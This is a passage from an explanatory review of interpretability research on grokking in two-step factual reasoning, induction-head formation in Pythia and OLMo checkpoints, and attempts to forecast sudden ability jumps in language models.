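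*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) reported that transformers trained on artificial facts can learn such reasoning by grokking, long after they have fitted their training examples. It also explained why standard transformers struggle to apply this skill to facts they have seen only individually. The early layers look up the first fact and produce the bridge. The later layers must then look up the second fact, but they may never have learned to do so if that fact is stored only in the early layers. A transformer that uses the same weights in every layer avoids this problem because its later layers can look up the same facts as its early ones.

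He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, studied this shared-weight design to find out what grokking adds. Their artificial world had 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The model saw every fact individually during training, but the two-step training questions used only 95% of the facts. They then tested whether the model could answer two-step questions about the other 5%.

The model fitted its training questions by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, its middle layers began to produce the correct bridge for the test questions. It learned to use the bridge to answer them only later, and its performance stabilised after a million steps. For facts that appeared in two-step training questions, however, the same path was already in place early on. He and colleagues conclude that grokking gradually connected the remaining facts to an existing way of reasoning rather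 than creating a new one.

They supported this by adding training questions that used each of the remaining facts in both the first and second steps. The model then answered the test questions within 300,000 steps, again by way of the bridge, and later adapted to new facts just as well as the model that had grokked. In this task, more varied data could therefore replace a long training run.

When the extra questions used the remaining facts only in the second step, the accuracy curve still looked like grokking, but the correct answers no longer came with a correct bridge in the middle layers. The researchers call this "fake grokking", which shows that a delayed rise in accuracy does not identify the mechanism behind it.

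The reasoning also transferred poorly to new facts. He and colleagues taught the trained models 2,000 new facts without any two-step questions about them. When a new fact was the first step of a question, a model that had learned the bridge path could often combine it with an old fact immediately. When the new fact was the second step, the model found the bridge but did not reach the answer. Models that had "fake grokked" memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones in either position.

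These results limit what grokking explains, though they do not contradict the account from modular addition. In both cases, a useful mechanism exists before test accuracy jumps. But an addition circuit works for every pair of numbers once it has formed, while a reasoning path works only for facts stored where it can reach them. The evidence about the path is also weaker than for addition, because He and colleagues identified the bridge by passing intermediate vectors through the unembedding, which shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Their results also may not apply to the standard transformers behind most language models.

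### Forecasting jumps in larger models

If jumps in large models come from circuits that form beforehand, researchers might be able to predict the jumps. Howe, who forecast induction in small transformers, also examined published checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of OLMo, another family of open language models. In all seven series of checkpoints, a previous-token head formed before the model could continue repeated sequences. In the second generation of OLMo, the model had the head but not the ability after 1 billion tokens, and it had gained the ability by the next checkpoint, at 21 billion.

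This confirms the order of events in larger models, but it doesn't show that we can predict when the jump will happen. The gap between those two checkpoints is too wide to tell how long before the jump the head appeared. All five Pythia series also jumped at the same checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens. They share the same batch size and context length, so there were no differences in timing to predict. The ability can also fade, as in the smallest Pythia model, where the strongest induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training.

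Another approach does not require knowing the circuit. Snell and colleagues (2024), as described by Barez and colleagues, fine-tuned small models on the task of interest. Fine-tuning makes an ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would, and the size of this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. They used that relationship to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. A factor of four is small compared with the several orders of magnitude over which GPT-3's arithmetic scores stayed near zero.

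Howe does not claim such forecasts would work for frontier models, the most capable ones. For most abilities of concern, nobody knows which circuit to watch. A company also usually trains its largest model only once, so it has no comparison runs in which the ability never develops and cannot directly measure how often a warning sign would be a false alarm. Howe suggests creating such runs deliberately, by removing the training data an ability needs or changing the architecture so that the ability cannot form.
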